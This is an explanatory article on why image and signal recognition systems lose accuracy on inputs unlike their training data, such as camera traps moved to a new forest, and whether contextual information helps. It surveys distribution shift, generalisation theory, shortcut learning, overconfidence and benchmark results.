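# Why AI recognition systems fail on inputs outside their training data, and whether context helps

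## What is an input outside the training data, and what counts as context?

Automatic recognition systems identify things from signals, such as the species in a photograph, the disease in a scan or the transmitter of a radar pulse. Most now learn to do this from training data, a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. They can be very accurate on new cases that resemble those examples but wrong on cases that don't, with no outward sign of error. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from conditions or classes that the training data did not represent; otherwise it is in-distribution. One proposed remedy is context, meaning information beyond the item itself. Both "OOD" and "context" cover several different things, and a method that helps with one kind of OOD input may not help with another.

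Wildlife cameras make a good running example. Ecologists attach "camera traps" to trees, an animal's heat or movement triggers the shutter, and software identifies the animal. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, calls these images a reference case for the problem because camera-trap models often fail at sites absent from their training data. Suppose a ranger moves a camera to another forest and keeps the same software.

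### Learned classifiers and stored signatures

A classifier is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in an item, here the pixels of a photograph, and outputs one score for each label on a list. During training, a program runs labelled photographs through the function, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A common measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the function gave to the correct label. For a photograph of a fox, the error is about 0.1 if "fox" got 90% and about 4.6 if it got 1%. After many passes, the developers freeze the parameters, and the function can then score unlabelled photographs.

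Google's *SpeciesNet* is a classifier of this kind. Birch and Morris (2026) report in *Where wild things roam* that it was trained on over 65 million images and has 2,498 categories. The classifier can only rank labels from that list, whatever the photograph shows. Google has added hand-written rules that return a genus, a family or just "animal" when no species scores well enough, and "unknown" when no other rule applies.

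Signature matching works by lookup instead. Engineers store a signature for each known thing, for example the frequency, pulse length and repetition rate of each known radar, and the system compares an incoming signal with the entries. If an entry agrees within a set tolerance, the system reports it; if none does, it reports no match. The library limits what a matcher can name, much as training data limit a classifier. But a classifier's parameters yield scores for every possible input, so it extrapolates. It can name a fox in a pose that no training photograph contains, and by the same mechanism it can attach "fox" to an animal that is nothing of the sort. A matcher with tight tolerances does neither. (With loose tolerances it will produce false matches too, but there an engineer has chosen the tolerance and can change it.)

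### Accuracy, confidence, calibration and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of inputs that receive the correct label, and it depends on which inputs one counts. Birch and Morris report that on held-out camera projects, SpeciesNet gives a species name 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names are correct. So about 78% of all inputs get a correct species name, and the rest get a wrong name or a less specific one.

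Confidence is the score that comes with the label, usually between 0 and 1. People act on this score. For example, Trap Tracker RT, the alerting software that Fergus describes, by default emails rangers when a species on their watch-list scores at least 0.50. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of labels that are correct. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the labels given at 0.8 are correct. A system that is well calibrated at the old cameras may not be in the new forest.

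AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. Suppose a program scores every photograph for unfamiliarity. If we pick at random one photograph of a species that was in the training data and one of a species that wasn't, the AUROC is the probability that the unfamiliar species gets the higher score. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 50%. Even when the AUROC is high, someone still has to choose the score at which the program flags a photograph as unfamiliar.

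### How the new forest can differ

The training data come from a joint distribution $P(x, y)$, where $x$ is the photograph and $y$ is the correct label. This distribution can be factored as either $P(y \mid x)P(x)$ or $P(x \mid y)P(y)$. Each textbook type of shift changes one factor in one of these products and holds the other fixed.

Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. The new forest is darker, ferns fill the lower half of the frame, and the ranger has hung the camera higher. The pictures are different, but the correct label for any given picture stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then tested only on cartoons. The classifier may still misclassify the cartoons, even though what makes something a cat has not changed.

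Class frequencies, $P(y)$, can also change while $P(x \mid y)$, the way each species looks on camera, stays the same. Statisticians call this prior probability shift, or label shift. For example, a roe deer might be twice as likely as a muntjac to produce a particular blurred photograph of hindquarters. If the old forest had equal numbers of both species, the probability that the photograph shows a roe deer is 2/3. If the new forest has nine muntjac for every roe deer, that probability falls to 2/(2 + 9), or 18%, and the best answer becomes muntjac.

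The correct answer flips only because the photograph is ambiguous. For a sharp picture that could only show a roe deer, the correct answer stays the same however rare roe deer become. For pictures like this, a change in class frequencies is a covariate shift, meaning that the same pictures appear in new proportions. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) rightly calls the difference between the two kinds of shift subtle.

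In concept shift, the relation between input and label, $P(y \mid x)$, changes while $P(x)$ stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* points to classes that people define relative to some frame of reference. For example, a project that sorts animals into "native" and "introduced" would label the same photograph of a grey squirrel "native" in Ohio and "introduced" in England, so the squirrel's appearance alone cannot determine the label.

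The last possibility is a novel class, a kind of animal that is not on the system's list. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) treats it as a separate change that the three standard definitions do not explicitly include. Those definitions compare probabilities over one set of labels, and a novel class's label is outside that set, so it has no probability to compare. Two animals found in Australia, the musky rat-kangaroo and the orange-footed scrubfowl, were missing from SpeciesNet's 2,498 categories, and Birch and Morris report that the Wildlife Observatory of Australia had to train its own version on pictures of them. Without such training, a system can at best give a correct but broader label or decline to answer.

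Terminology varies between papers. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for the arrival of novel classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines label shift in the usual way, as a change in $P(y)$, but illustrates it with a picture in which a new class appears. A claim that a method "handles label shift" can therefore mean that it handles changes in how often known classes occur, or that it handles new classes, which is far harder.

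Real relocations also combine more than one kind of shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test datasets for such shifts, lists what varies from one camera trap to the next: illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequencies of the animals. Most of these are covariate shifts, but the last is a change in class frequencies. The camera-trap dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, with 182 species as labels. Each camera counts as an environment, meaning a setting with its own distribution of pictures and labels. The cameras in the out-of-distribution test set supply no training pictures.

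Separating training locations from test locations was once unusual. According to *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019), most earlier work on automatic labelling used the same camera locations for training and testing, which measures how well a model does at locations in its training data but not at new ones.

Whether an input is out-of-distribution also depends on the training set it is compared with. Fergus tested four models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The images were chosen because they were independent of the training data of one of the models, DeepFaune-SSA, a regional model that learned 33 African taxa from 52,292 images. That doesn't establish whether they are out-of-distribution for SpeciesNet, which was trained on 65 million images.

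### Four things called context

The word "context" is even less precise. Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025), in *Context in object detection*, reviewed more than 265 publications and found competing definitions. One covers the locations and identities of objects, the time of day, the season and the temperature, while another includes any available information beyond the local visual features of an image. The term "context-aware AI" has a separate meaning in business marketing, where it usually refers to software connected to a company's own data and processes, as in MIT Technology Review's *Making the case for context-aware AI* (2026), sponsored content made with the software firm Celonis. Research on recognition uses "context" in at least four ways, and evidence that context helps in one sense does not show that it helps in the others.

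In computer vision, context often means the surroundings within the image. Jamali and colleagues separate local context, the pixels and objects next to the item, from global context, the whole scene. In their example, an object in a poor picture is hard to identify by itself, but is probably a keyboard if it sits in front of a monitor and beside a mouse. Researchers claim that surroundings help with small, blurred or half-hidden objects and save computation by narrowing down where to look. For the camera trap, the surroundings are the ferns, the stream and the other animals in the frame, which change when the camera moves. The same review lists objects outside their usual setting among the field's continuing difficulties.

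Recorded variables are facts stored alongside the item: the place and time of a photograph, the age of a patient. Their main claimed use is to separate look-alikes. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, give the example of the European toad and the spiny toad, which look similar but tend to live in different parts of Europe. Write $c$ for place and time. If the picture and the place are independent of each other once the species is known, Bayes' rule gives

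$$P(y \mid x, c) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x)\,P(y \mid c)}{P(y)}$$

and if one also treats all species as equally common overall, the denominator drops out. What remains is the image classifier's score for each species times the probability of finding that species there at that time of year. Say the classifier gives 60% to the spiny toad and 40% to the European toad, and records from the area put the odds at 5% to 95%. The products are 0.03 and 0.38, and after rescaling the European toad has 93%.

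Mac Aodha and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is not strictly true, since the background of a photograph also gives information about where it was taken. Their location model has its own training data, which records where people have seen a species but not where they looked and found none. The model assumes that a species is absent where nobody has reported it, which they call a very strong assumption.

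Google warns that SpeciesNet may label an English photograph "kangaroo" unless the user supplies the country, in which case a simple rule replaces a disallowed species with a broader group. In *Reviving the Context*, Pahuja, Tu and colleagues (2024) also use the fact that some species are unlikely in some places, such as a tiger in Africa. But they use place, time and the biological family tree only during training, in the hope that the image model will learn features that hold up at new cameras. The trained model identifies animals from the image alone, so it is not context-aware in the strict sense of predicting from an item and its context together. Its results therefore cannot show how much knowing the location helps at the moment of identification.

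Readings from other sensors are a third source of context. In *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020), Beery, Cole and Gjoka paired each camera with satellite images of its location and asked whether such data could help a model name species at cameras absent from its training set. A satellite image describes the place, whereas a thermal camera aimed at the same scene would measure the animal a second time. Combining such readings into one estimate is called sensor fusion. Its claimed benefit is that one instrument registers what another misses, such as a warm body in the dark where an ordinary camera records only black.

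In the fourth meaning, context is a batch of unlabeled inputs from the same environment. A few hundred photographs from the new forest reveal much about its light, vegetation and camera angle, even before anyone has labeled the animals. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) presents a model with two networks. One condenses the batch into a summary that does not depend on the order of the items, and the other predicts the new item's label from that item and the summary. The paper's motivating example is medical imaging. Magnetic resonance scanners of different brands produce somewhat different images, so a disease classifier should work slightly differently for each brand, and a batch of scans can show which kind of scanner is in use.

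In *Context is Environment* (2023), Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues object that a single summary dilutes the detail in individual examples. Their model instead takes in earlier inputs one by one as they arrive. It has no context for the first photograph from a new forest, so it behaves like an ordinary classifier. As more photographs come in, its predictions should move towards those of a classifier built for that forest.

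Both groups hope to fix failures that occur when the relation between input and label varies from one environment to the next. This is a narrower goal than helping with unfamiliar inputs in general. Müller and colleagues themselves conclude that a context-aware model has no advantage over a standard one under pure covariate shift, where the forest looks different but the correct label for each picture stays the same.

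## Why do recognisers trained on a fixed dataset fail on unfamiliar inputs?

When the ranger moves the camera, the software enters a setting that played no part in its training. Training makes the average error small on one sample. For $n$ photographs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and an error measure $\ell$, the training program looks for the function $f$ with the lowest value of

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

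Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation, but we will call it ordinary training. A type of photograph that makes up 1% of the sample gets about 1% of the weight in this average. A type that never occurs gets none, so the function's output on it doesn't affect the average.

### The guarantee holds for one distribution

Low error on a sample does say something about new photographs, under one condition. Suppose the developers set aside $m$ labelled photographs, drawn at random from the same distribution $P$ as the training data, and count the share that the finished classifier gets wrong, $\hat R_{\text{test}}(f)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, this share is close to the true error rate $R_P(f)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

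$$\left| R_P(f) - \hat R_{\text{test}}(f) \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For 10,000 photographs and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.014. If a classifier mislabels 5% of the photographs, its true error rate is therefore between 3.6% and 6.4%, unless the sample is unusually unrepresentative, which happens at most one time in twenty.

A second formula covers the training itself. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of university notes, gives an error bound with two terms for differences between training and use. If there are no such differences, both terms are zero, and with high probability

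$$R_P(\hat f) \le \min_{f \in H} R_P(f) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{VC(H)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the trained function, $H$ is the set of functions that the parameters can express, and $C$ is a constant. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, $VC(H)$, measures how flexible $H$ is by the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in $H$ can label in every possible way. The bound is usually too loose to be useful for large networks, so developers rely on held-out photographs instead.

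In both formulas, the error on the left is measured on the same distribution $P$ that the data on the right are drawn from. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) state in *A theory of learning from different domains* that this theory assumes training and test data come from some fixed distribution. A million more photographs from the old forest would shrink the square roots but still leave the error rate in the new forest unconstrained. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, call the single-distribution condition an untestable assumption that developers make every time they use ordinary training.

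### Many functions fit the data and disagree elsewhere

The line $y = x$ passes through the three data points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and so does the curve $y = x + x(x-1)(x-2)$. At $x = 1.5$ the two are fairly close, at 1.5 and 1.125, but at $x = 5$ the line gives 5 and the curve gives 65. A third curve, $y = x - x(x-1)(x-2)$, also passes through the points and gives −55 at $x = 5$. All three have zero training error, so minimising training error gives no reason to choose one over another.

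D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many functions that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In one of their examples, an epidemic forecast, the standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a patient stays infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is susceptible, infections grow exponentially at rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early case counts determine only that difference.

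Suppose the counts grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. The pairs $\beta = 0.6$, $D = 2$ and $\beta = 0.2$, $D = 10$ fit this growth equally well, but the epidemic peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 15% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and which pair the fitting program returned depended on its starting guess for $D$. A wrong type of model can't explain this, because they generated the data from the same model they were fitting.

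They then looked for the same effect in image recognition by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines chance choices such as the starting parameters. All of them got about 75.9% of the ordinary test photographs right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated one.

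In their medical example, D'Amour and colleagues use ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease, again differing only in random choices, this time in the last stage of training. The training images came from four types of camera. Calibration curves for two of the networks almost coincide on these four types but differ markedly on a fifth, although that test had only 287 images. A clinic using the fifth type would have to interpret the same confidence score differently depending on which of the two networks it had.

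In these experiments, the random seed accounts for only a few points of a very large drop in accuracy. The 50 copies averaged 19.7% on the pixelated photographs, and every one did badly. The authors, however, describe their method as conservative, since changing the seed explores only a small part of the possible functions. The copies also shared their architecture, data and training algorithm. If those lead to the same wrong function each time, all the copies will fail.

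### Shortcuts lower the training error

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers placed the shapes elsewhere, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing because it had learned position instead of shape.

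At least three features distinguish the stars from the moons in the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the stars are larger. Nothing in the data shows that shape is the intended feature, though people assume it is. Position was probably easier for this network to compute, because it only had to add up brightness over each quarter of the picture and combine the sums.

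Classifiers also learn shortcuts when they already use the proper cue. Suppose that foxes and badgers are equally common at the old cameras, and that an animal's outline indicates the right species 90% of the time. Foxes there usually pass on the left of the frame and badgers on the right, so position also indicates the right species 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the outline's. A classifier that uses outline alone is right 90% of the time, and its average error, by the logarithmic measure from the camera-trap example, is 0.33. If it combines both cues optimally, it is still right 90% of the time, but its average error falls to 0.18 because it can be more confident when the cues agree. Training minimises that error, so it will favour using both cues.

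In the new forest the paths run differently, so position no longer helps identify the species. The classifier that uses only outline still gets 90% right. The one that uses both cues gets 70% right, and in one photograph out of twenty it gives the wrong species with 99% confidence. Nobody could have predicted this from accuracy at the old cameras, where both classifiers scored the same.

The error measure also limits what a network learns once it has found a shortcut. The measure's slope with respect to the correct label's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the confidence in that label, so a photograph that already gets 99% pushes the parameters only a fiftieth as hard as one that gets 50%. Once a shortcut has brought most of the training photographs to high confidence, little pressure remains to learn anything else from them. Geirhos and colleagues say more generally that the usual measure encourages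 networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and that a modified measure can force a network to use all the available information.

Whether more data would help depends on the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image doesn't show. If so, the most accurate function for the training distribution has to use the ink, and more images from the same clinics wouldn't change that. With the stars and moons, shape alone gives perfect accuracy, and a few training pictures with the shapes in other places would break the link between shape and position. For real datasets, Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcuts, such as a grassy background for cows or a hospital's metal marker on X-rays, rarely disappear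 just because a dataset grows.

### Why the wrong answer can come with high confidence

Most classifiers turn their scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ for the $K$ known labels into confidences with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}$$

The confidences always add up to 100%, even if the musky rat-kangaroo isn't on the list of species. The softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 0 give confidences of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of −8 and −10. If every score is low, that might be a sign that the photograph resembles nothing in the training data, but the confidences don't show whether the scores were low.

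The classifier has to name something, but it could in principle spread its confidence evenly over the labels. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network instead becomes highly confident in one label on inputs far from its training data. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

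If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. The difference between the top score and any other then grows linearly with the factor, and confidence in the top label approaches 100%. For example, with two classes and no offset, scaling the input fivefold raises a score difference from 2 to 10 and the confidence from 88% to 99.995%. An offset changes these figures but not the limit. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two labels have identical linear coefficients in a region. The authors think identical coefficients hardly ever occur in a normally trained network.

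Hein and colleagues tested this on images of random noise, which they scaled up until a network gave 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28 for one trained on house numbers. The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness and a scaled-up image is no longer valid. But when the researchers forced the scaled images back into the valid range, normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them.

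A radial basis function network, by contrast, scores an input by its closeness to stored training points, and each point's contribution shrinks rapidly with distance. When an input is far from all of them, every score is close to zero, and each of the $K$ labels gets a probability of about $1/K$. This behaviour is much closer to that of a signature matcher with tight tolerances.

One can also train an ordinary network to be unsure by adding noise images to its training data and penalising confident answers on them, as Hein and colleagues did. For a network trained on ten classes of small photographs, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten labels, and the error rate on normal photographs hardly changed. But on photographs from another collection with different kinds of objects, average confidence stayed at 76.4%.

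This last result limits what the theorem explains. A photograph of an unknown animal has pixel values in the normal range and shows fur, legs and undergrowth, like thousands of training photographs. High confidence in such a case more likely comes from features the animal shares with a known species. Geirhos and colleagues describe an abstract pattern that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty, perhaps because it contains something like strings or a curved body.

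### How much can theory promise in a new setting?

Without any link between the old forest and the new one, no guarantee is possible. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues worked out what a link would have to consist of. For problems with two labels, and for any function $h$ in the set $H$, they proved that

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The left-hand side is the target error, the error rate in the new forest. The term $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the source error, the error rate in the old forest. Ordinary training reduces only this term.

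The second term measures the distance between the two distributions of photographs, $D_S$ and $D_T$. Any two functions in $H$ disagree at some rate in the old forest and at some rate in the new one. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs of functions, so half the distance lies between 0 and 1. It is large when two functions agree on the old photographs but disagree on the new ones, as the line and the cubic curve do. Estimating the distance requires no labels, but using a finite sample adds a further error term that shrinks as the sample grows.

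The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of the two error rates that any single function in $H$ can achieve. If no function in $H$ does well in both forests, we can't expect training in one to produce a good classifier for the other.

With a source error of 5%, half a distance of 10% and a $\lambda$ of 4%, the target error is at most 19%. If half the distance is 95%, the limit becomes 104%, which every classifier satisfies. Flexible networks normally have distances this large. If some function in $H$ can use the ferns and the light to tell the two forests apart, it will hardly ever disagree with a function that always answers "old forest" in the old forest, but will almost always disagree with it in the new one, so half the distance is close to 100%. A more flexible $H$ can lower $\lambda$, but it tends to raise the distance.

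The classifier may still work even when the upper limit on its error is too high to be useful. The distance in the bound depends on the worst pair of functions in $H$, and the trained classifier may ignore ferns entirely. The ranger can't determine from the bound whether it does.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that $\lambda$ is indispensable even under covariate shift, where every picture keeps its correct label. In the paper's example, points lie along a line at small, equal steps. The odd-numbered points are the source data and all have the label 0. The even-numbered points are the target data and all have the label 1. The classifier must be a threshold, which gives label 1 to everything below some value and 0 to everything above it.

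No point has two different labels, so covariate shift holds. The two sets interleave, so their distance by the measure above is tiny. Yet the best threshold for the source data labels almost every point 0 and is wrong on nearly all the target data. The example is contrived, since correct labels seldom alternate so finely in real data, but the accompanying theorem is general. Without labelled examples from the new setting, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and a small distance, or under covariate shift and a small $\lambda$.

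This matters in practice because $\lambda$ depends on the correct labels in the new setting, which the user lacks. Orouji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets*, reviewed methods that align data from different laboratories so that one model can work on all of them. They warn that these methods can do more harm than good if the datasets aren't suitable for combining, and that biologists have hardly studied when datasets are suitable.

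### Methods designed for new settings

If training data come from several environments, researchers can try to make a network learn only what those environments have in common. This is called domain generalisation, and dozens of methods for it had been published by 2020. CORAL penalises the network if its internal features have different means and covariances in different environments. Group distributionally robust optimisation gives extra weight to the environments with the largest errors. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every environment.

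Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that comparisons between such methods were unfair. Each method has settings to choose, and a researcher who chooses them using results from the test environment has information that a real user wouldn't have. Many researchers didn't report how they chose their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a common test with seven image datasets, and ran ordinary training and eight specialised methods under the same rules. They tried the same number of random settings for each method and repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

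When the researchers chose settings using only the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in new environments, and CORAL, the best of the specialised methods, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of their three rules for choosing settings. Their version of ordinary training also outperformed previously published results, which they attributed to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning.

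One large difference does not show in the averages. It appears on a dataset of coloured digits, where the link between colour and label changes from one environment to the next. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they instead chose among each method's 20 trials using labelled data from the test environment, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM could produce a better classifier for this kind of change, but there was no way to identify it from the training environments.

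*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes another reason for the disappointing averages. Penalties such as CORAL's are meant to narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar environments, but they may also make a network fit its training data less well, and this harm can outweigh the benefit. The paper's remedy is to apply the penalty only among solutions that already minimise the training error.

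The 2020 DomainBed results cover the methods and fairly small networks of that time. They are good evidence that the benefits of those methods had been overstated, but they don't show whether later methods do better.

### Networks can extrapolate when their assumptions fit

A learned function can work outside its training data if the assumptions used to fit it happen to be correct there. If the true relation in the three-point example is a straight line, somebody who fits only straight lines will be right at $x = 5$ and at $x = 5{,}000$, even though the three points don't establish that the relation is straight.

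Networks have assumptions of this kind built in. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut with the stars and moons. It applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so whatever it learns about a star at the top right also holds for a star at the top left, where no training picture had one. This extrapolation works because a star remains a star when it moves, but the same design would be a handicap in a task where position mattered. A convolutional network could also still use other shortcuts, such as telling stars from moons by counting white pixels.

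Developers can also add assumptions through the training data. If they randomly crop and recolour the training photographs but keep the labels, they in effect train the network to disregard framing and colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as removing features, and say it helps if the removed features happen to be the cues that vary between environments. Broader training data seems to help as well. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network first trained on 300 million images. It classified 55.5% of the pixelated photographs correctly, against 19.7% for ResNet-50, though chance differences between copies of the network were still several times larger on these photographs than on the ordinary test.

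The right assumption often has to come from information that the training data don't contain. Epidemiologists, for example, take the infectious period from studies of patients rather than trying to estimate it from early case counts. If those studies put $D$ at ten days, a growth rate of 0.1 per day means that $\beta$ must be 0.2, and the forecast peak is 15%.

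## How much accuracy is lost in a new setting?

The ranger can't learn from theory how much the move will reduce accuracy, so somebody has to measure it. Researchers usually train a recogniser in some settings, then compare its accuracy on new inputs from those settings with its accuracy in settings that supplied no training data. Camera traps suit this well because the camera is fixed and no photographer chooses the shot, so researchers can change the place and keep the species the same.

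### New cameras in the same region

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 animal labels. They reserved nine randomly chosen cameras for testing and used another to decide when to stop training. For the other ten, they trained on images from even-numbered days and tested on images from odd-numbered days. That left 13,553 training images, 15,827 test images from familiar cameras and 23,275 from new ones.

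Their network classified 80.9% of the images correctly at familiar cameras and 59.0% at new ones. When they cropped each image to a box around the animal, the figures were 91.9% and 80.4%. Cropping halves the loss, from 22 percentage points to 11, but it doesn't reduce the relative increase in errors. The error rate at new cameras is 2.4 times the rate at familiar ones with cropping, and 2.2 times without. Cropping removes most of the background, so background can't be the whole explanation. The mix of species was also similar across the two groups of cameras, and the researchers doubt that it accounts for the loss.

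Adding more images from the same ten cameras improved accuracy at new cameras only slightly. Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the training images in separate runs, using cropped images, and accuracy at new cameras was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. They also estimated that a species needs about 10,000 training examples for the error rate at new cameras to match the rate that 500 examples give at familiar cameras, but the trend lines behind this estimate fit the data loosely.

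Accuracy fell less at new cameras for finding animals than for naming them. The team trained separate programs to draw a box around each animal and scored them by mean average precision, which combines how many animals a program finds with how many of its boxes are right. On single frames, the score fell from about 77% at the cameras used in training to about 71% at new ones. When the program could use its most confident frame from each burst of up to five, it scored about 85% at both sets of cameras.

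The naming errors could have high confidence scores. In one burst from a new camera, the network labelled a bobcat "cat" in all three frames with an average confidence of 0.82, well above Trap Tracker RT's default threshold for alerts.

The familiar test is fairly easy because training and test days alternate, so the same camera took training images the day before. Beery and colleagues chose this split because dividing the data at a single date added other difficulties. Vegetation and animals changed with the seasons, so a camera's setting can become new even if the camera never moves.

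### Three million images from 18 studies

A classifier trained on images from many more than ten cameras might do better. In *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier called MLWIC2 on images from 18 studies in ten US states. They started with 6.3 million images, half of them of cattle, and capped each species at 100,000 images per location, which left 2.98 million. The classifier has 58 labels for species or groups of species and one for empty images. The researchers trained it on a random 90% of the remaining images and tested it on the other 10%, then on four North American collections that had supplied no training images.

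| Test images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% from the same studies | about 298,000 | 96.8% |
| Saskatchewan | 5,200 | 91.3% |
| Caltech Camera Traps | 218,147 | 56.2% |
| ENA24 | 5,285 | 50.7% |
| Missouri | 5,008 | 36.3% |

Accuracy therefore falls by 5 to 60 percentage points, depending on the collection. Neither the 91% highlighted in the paper's abstract nor the 36% that critics tend to quote is typical. Accuracy across all four collections combined is 56%, mainly because the Caltech collection is so large. For Missouri, the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses 65.2% of the time, which may be enough for someone who only wants a shortlist.

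The 96.8% probably overstates the classifier's accuracy even in familiar places. Camera traps often take several frames per trigger, so a random split of images can put one frame in the training set and a nearly identical one in the test set.

The Caltech result can be roughly compared with the 2018 experiment, whose 20 cameras belong to the same collection. The 2018 network was trained on images from ten of those cameras and got 58.9% right at nine new ones, with empty images included. MLWIC2 was trained on about 200 times as many images and got 56.2% right on the collection as a whole. The two tests used different images and different lists of labels, so they don't show that the 2018 network was better, but the millions of extra images from elsewhere gave MLWIC2 no obvious advantage.

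Tabak and colleagues also trained models on different numbers of studies, from one to 18, and accuracy on the outside collections rose with the number of studies. In the 2018 experiment, by contrast, accuracy at new cameras hardly changed once there were more than two training cameras. The two results are compatible if accuracy depends on how much the training settings differ from each other, because ten cameras in one region are more alike than 18 studies with their own ways of placing cameras.

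It isn't clear why the system did so well on the Saskatchewan images. The team supplied those images itself, while the other three collections came from other groups, so the Saskatchewan images may have been taken and labelled more like the training data.

As in 2018, accuracy fell less on the simpler task. A second MLWIC2 model, which only separates empty images from those with an animal, scored 97.3% on the random 10% and between 90.6% and 94.1% on collections from South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand. However, accuracy with two labels can be misleading, because a program that labels every image "empty" scores 90% on a collection where 90% of images are empty.

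SpeciesNet, a current system, gave the correct species name for 78% of inputs from new settings. Calculating the loss in accuracy would also require the matching figure for familiar projects.

### Hospitals, wheat fields and satellites

WILDS, the collection of test datasets by Koh and colleagues, extends the comparison to other kinds of recogniser. These are some of its results for ordinary training:

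| What the system identifies | What is new in the test | Measure | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap images | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumour tissue in slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batches | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Wheat heads in field images | Countries | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |

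Macro F1 scores each species by combining the share of its images that the classifier identifies with how often the classifier is right when it names that species. It then averages these scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The 16-point drop for camera traps therefore isn't comparable with the 22-point drop in accuracy in the 2018 experiment.

Comparing accuracy in two settings is fair only if the new one isn't inherently harder. Wheat heads are difficult to pick out where the crop is dense, and even a model trained in a region with dense crops would struggle there. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second wheat model on a mixture of images that included the new countries, and tested both models on images from those countries. The 63.3% in the table is the second model's score, so the 14-point gap is due to what was missing from the training data, not the difficulty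 of the fields. They handled the cell and satellite images the same way. For the camera traps they compared scores on different images, which is reasonable because they chose the test cameras at random from the 323.

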